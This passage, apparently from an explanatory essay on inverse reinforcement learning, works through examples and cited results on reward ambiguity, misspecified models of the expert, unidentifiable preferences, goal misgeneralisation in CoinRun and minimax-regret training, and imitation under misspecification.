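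Even an entropy-regularised expert can break this condition. Suppose the left road leads to a junction where one turn is worth 1 and the other is disastrous, while the right road leads to a junction where both turns are worth 0.8. Left is better. But with $\alpha = 1$, the expert gains an entropy bonus of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ from the free choice on the right, and goes right about 62 per cent of the time. A learner who assumes a Boltzmann-rational expert will conclude that right is better, and lose 0.2 by choosing it.

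Checking the reward's fit to the demonstrations would not expose the mistake. Skalse and Abate point out that any policy that takes every action with positive probability is exactly Boltzmann-rational for some reward. A flexible reward table can therefore reproduce all of an expert's biases, and its held-out likelihood will be as high as if the assumed model of the expert were correct. Alice's last-day effort was hard to explain only because her reward had a single unknown parameter.

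Errors about the discount factor or the dynamics can be worse. Skalse and Abate prove that none of the three models tolerates any such error, however small, and that the learned reward can be almost unrelated to the true one. For the discount factor, potential shaping explains why. A learner who assumes $\hat\gamma$ can add $\hat\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to a reward without changing its fit. If the true discount factor is $\gamma$, the added term equals

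$$\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\right] + (\hat\gamma - \gamma)\,\Phi(s').$$

The part in brackets is harmless, but the leftover term is not. If some state has a potential of 1,000 and $\hat\gamma$ is too high by 0.01, the agent collects 10 points of spurious reward on every step that ends there. Ambiguity leaves the potential undetermined, and the wrong discount factor lets it affect the agent's behavior, so neither cause alone explains the failure. These theorems describe the worst case, and a method that keeps rewards small also limits the leftover term.

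### Telling the two causes apart

More demonstrations from the same environment will not distinguish a wrong model from a right one that fits equally well, but demonstrations from new environments often will. For example, suppose a diner chooses between a snack now, worth 1, and a meal after a wait, worth 4. The diner's discount factor is 0.5 per hour, with $\beta = 1$, but an observer assumes it is 0.9 and wants to infer the meal's value, $x$.

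At a restaurant with a one-hour wait, the meal is worth 2 to the diner before the wait, and the diner waits for it 73 per cent of the time. The observer solves $0.9x - 1 = 1$ and gets $x \approx 2.2$. No other value fits, so the estimate is unambiguous, and its predictions are perfect. Further visits would confirm it. But if the meal were available at once, it would be worth 4 to the diner. An agent relying on the estimate would order a different dish worth 3, and the diner would lose 1 point.

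At a second restaurant the wait is three hours. The meal is worth 0.5 in advance, and the diner waits 38 per cent of the time, from which the observer infers $x \approx 0.7$. No single value fits both restaurants, and with equal amounts of data from each, the best compromise is about 1.6. This predicts that the diner waits 60 per cent of the time at the first restaurant and 54 per cent at the second. The estimate would stay at about 1.6 even with unlimited data from both.

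Evaluators can distinguish ambiguity from a wrong model by fitting rewards to demonstrations from several environments. Under ambiguity, several rewards fit, and new environments rule some of them out. When the model is wrong, each environment may have a reward that fits it, but no single reward fits them all. If this remains true as the data grow, and the form of the reward is flexible enough, the model of the expert or of the environment is probably wrong.

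Suppose the observer now treats the discount factor $\gamma$ as unknown too. The first restaurant no longer determines $x$, because 4 with a factor of 0.5 fits as well as 2.2 with 0.9. Enlarging the model has replaced misspecification with ambiguity, which the second restaurant can resolve. The two restaurants give $\gamma x = 2$ and $\gamma^3 x = 0.5$, so $\gamma = 0.5$ and $x = 4$. Varied environments therefore help with both causes, provided the model includes the expert's actual bias. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and co-authors in which wrong models of the expert led to large errors in the reward, and more accurate models reduced them.

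The test can also miss an error. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if an effective treatment existed. A reward for smoking predicts his behaviour in a wide range of circumstances, but they argue that he may not value smoking at all, and that standard IRL would not find his true values even with unlimited data from random scenarios. Someone who defines a person's reward by what that person would choose would reject this argument, so the disagreement is partly about what IRL is meant to recover. Steinhardt and Evans mention the compromise of relying on choices people make after sufficient reflection, but say that it is still difficult to turn this into a workable algorithm.

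### When the observer assumes nothing about the expert

Even if a wider model of the expert helps, one that allows for every possible bias cannot identify the reward from the expert's policy. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe an agent as a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, a function that turns any reward into a policy. An observer who knows the agent's policy $\pi$ perfectly looks for pairs that satisfy $p(R) = \pi$. Every reward belongs to such a pair, because the planner could ignore the reward and always produce $\pi$.

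A preference for simple explanations does not solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair, and show that three absurd pairs are close to the simplest possible:

- a reward of zero, with a planner that produces $\pi$ whatever the reward is
- a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for anything else, with a planner that maximises only the next reward
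- the negative of that reward, with a planner that minimises the next reward

Any pair that explains the behaviour is enough to compute $\pi$, so its program cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for $\pi$. The programs for the absurd pairs are only a few lines longer than that shortest program.

They also show that preferring simpler explanations cannot determine the sign of a reward. If a sensible reward and planner explain the behaviour, so do the negated reward and a planner that flips the sign back, and the two descriptions have similar lengths. The sign matters because a machine that adopts the negated reward will use its own planner, and so would competently pursue what the person wants least. Recording the person in more environments does not help, since the negated reward and its planner produce the same behaviour there too.

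Some steps in the argument are weaker. Program length depends on the programming language, and a contrived language could make the sensible pair the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their claims to "reasonable" languages, which nobody has satisfactorily defined. They also only conjecture that the sensible pair is more complex than the absurd ones, though the result about signs does not depend on this. Part of their evidence is that any account of human bias must explain details such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine.

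None of this rules out IRL with some assumptions about the planner. People regularly judge what others want and what mistakes they make, which Armstrong and Mindermann attribute to shared "normative assumptions" about what counts as roughly rational. They hope that a few such assumptions, plus enough data, will determine the rest. They mention one promising first attempt, a method whose planner starts out noisily rational and then adapts to the expert's behaviour.

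### Policies that learn the wrong goal from the right reward

A policy can fail in a similar way even when the designer supplies the correct reward. In goal misgeneralisation, a trained policy keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue a goal that matched the intended one only in training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) reported the first demonstrations. One used CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts on the left, avoids obstacles and is rewarded for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters moved it to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Placing the coin randomly in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the failure.

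The agent's policy did not even match its separate estimate of how valuable each situation was. The estimate was highest beside the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. Yet when the experimenters made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it reached the wall.

Langosco and colleagues compare the failure in CoinRun to the ambiguity in IRL. "Reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" require the same behaviour in every training level, just as several rewards can explain the same demonstrations. But in CoinRun the designer already has the right reward and doesn't need to infer it from an expert. The ambiguity is in which goal the policy will pursue outside the training levels.

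Both failures can occur in one project, because a reward learned by IRL is still used to train a policy. An evaluator with access to the true reward can tell them apart by scoring the policy in the new environment under both rewards. If a capable policy scores badly under the learned reward, it has learned some other goal. If it scores well under the learned reward but badly under the true one, the learned reward is wrong.

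In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain why a few informative levels may not be enough. They call a level distinguishing if an agent pursuing the wrong goal there can lose true reward. Suppose total reward lies between 0 and 1, distinguishing levels make up 1 per cent of training, and training stops when average reward is within 0.01 of the best possible. A policy that earns nothing on any distinguishing level can meet that standard.

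They propose minimising the largest regret over all levels instead of maximising the average reward. A policy that can observe which level it is in could in principle act optimally in each one, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within 0.01 of that minimum gets at most 0.01 less reward than the optimal policy on any level, however rare the level was in training.

They tested the idea in three small maze games. Training on randomly drawn levels needed about 10 per cent of them to be distinguishing in two of the games, and about 1 per cent in the third. Methods that search for levels with high regret usually needed fewer. The strongest of these methods, when given the best achievable reward in each level, worked at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000. When it had to estimate that reward from experience, it did worse than training on random levels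 in the most complex game.

This remedy does not carry over directly to IRL. Abdel Sadek and colleagues search for the worst environment under a known reward, which they assume reliably distinguishes levels. An IRL learner has no such reward. If it used its learned reward to search for high-regret levels, it could miss the levels where that reward is wrong.

### When the aim is to imitate

An incorrect learned reward does no harm if the aim is only to imitate the expert under the training conditions and the reward leads to the right behaviour. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) describes IRL as this kind of imitation. The learner picks a policy that minimises its largest shortfall from the expert across a class of possible rewards, and a policy that matches the expert exactly has no shortfall under any of them.

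That defence requires a learner that can match the expert. A humanoid robot's body differs from a person's, and a robot arm without a sense of touch may be unable to insert a peg as deftly as a human hand. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues call this misspecification too, although here the problem is the limited range of policies available to the learner. A better algorithm or more computation cannot remove the resulting error. This kind of misspecification also undermines the common short cut of starting practice runs from states in the expert's demonstrations. A robot might learn to finish a backflip from halfway through but be unable to reach that point. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues show that it helps to add starting states that the learner's own best policies would reach.

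Even if the environment stays the same, the ambiguity matters again when the learner cannot match the demonstrator and has to choose between mistakes. Suppose a waiter carries soup to a table in one minute without spilling any. A robot in the same restaurant can either take one minute and spill some, or take two minutes and spill none. The waiter may care mainly about speed or mainly about spills, and the demonstrations are consistent with either, so they don't show which of the robot's options is better.
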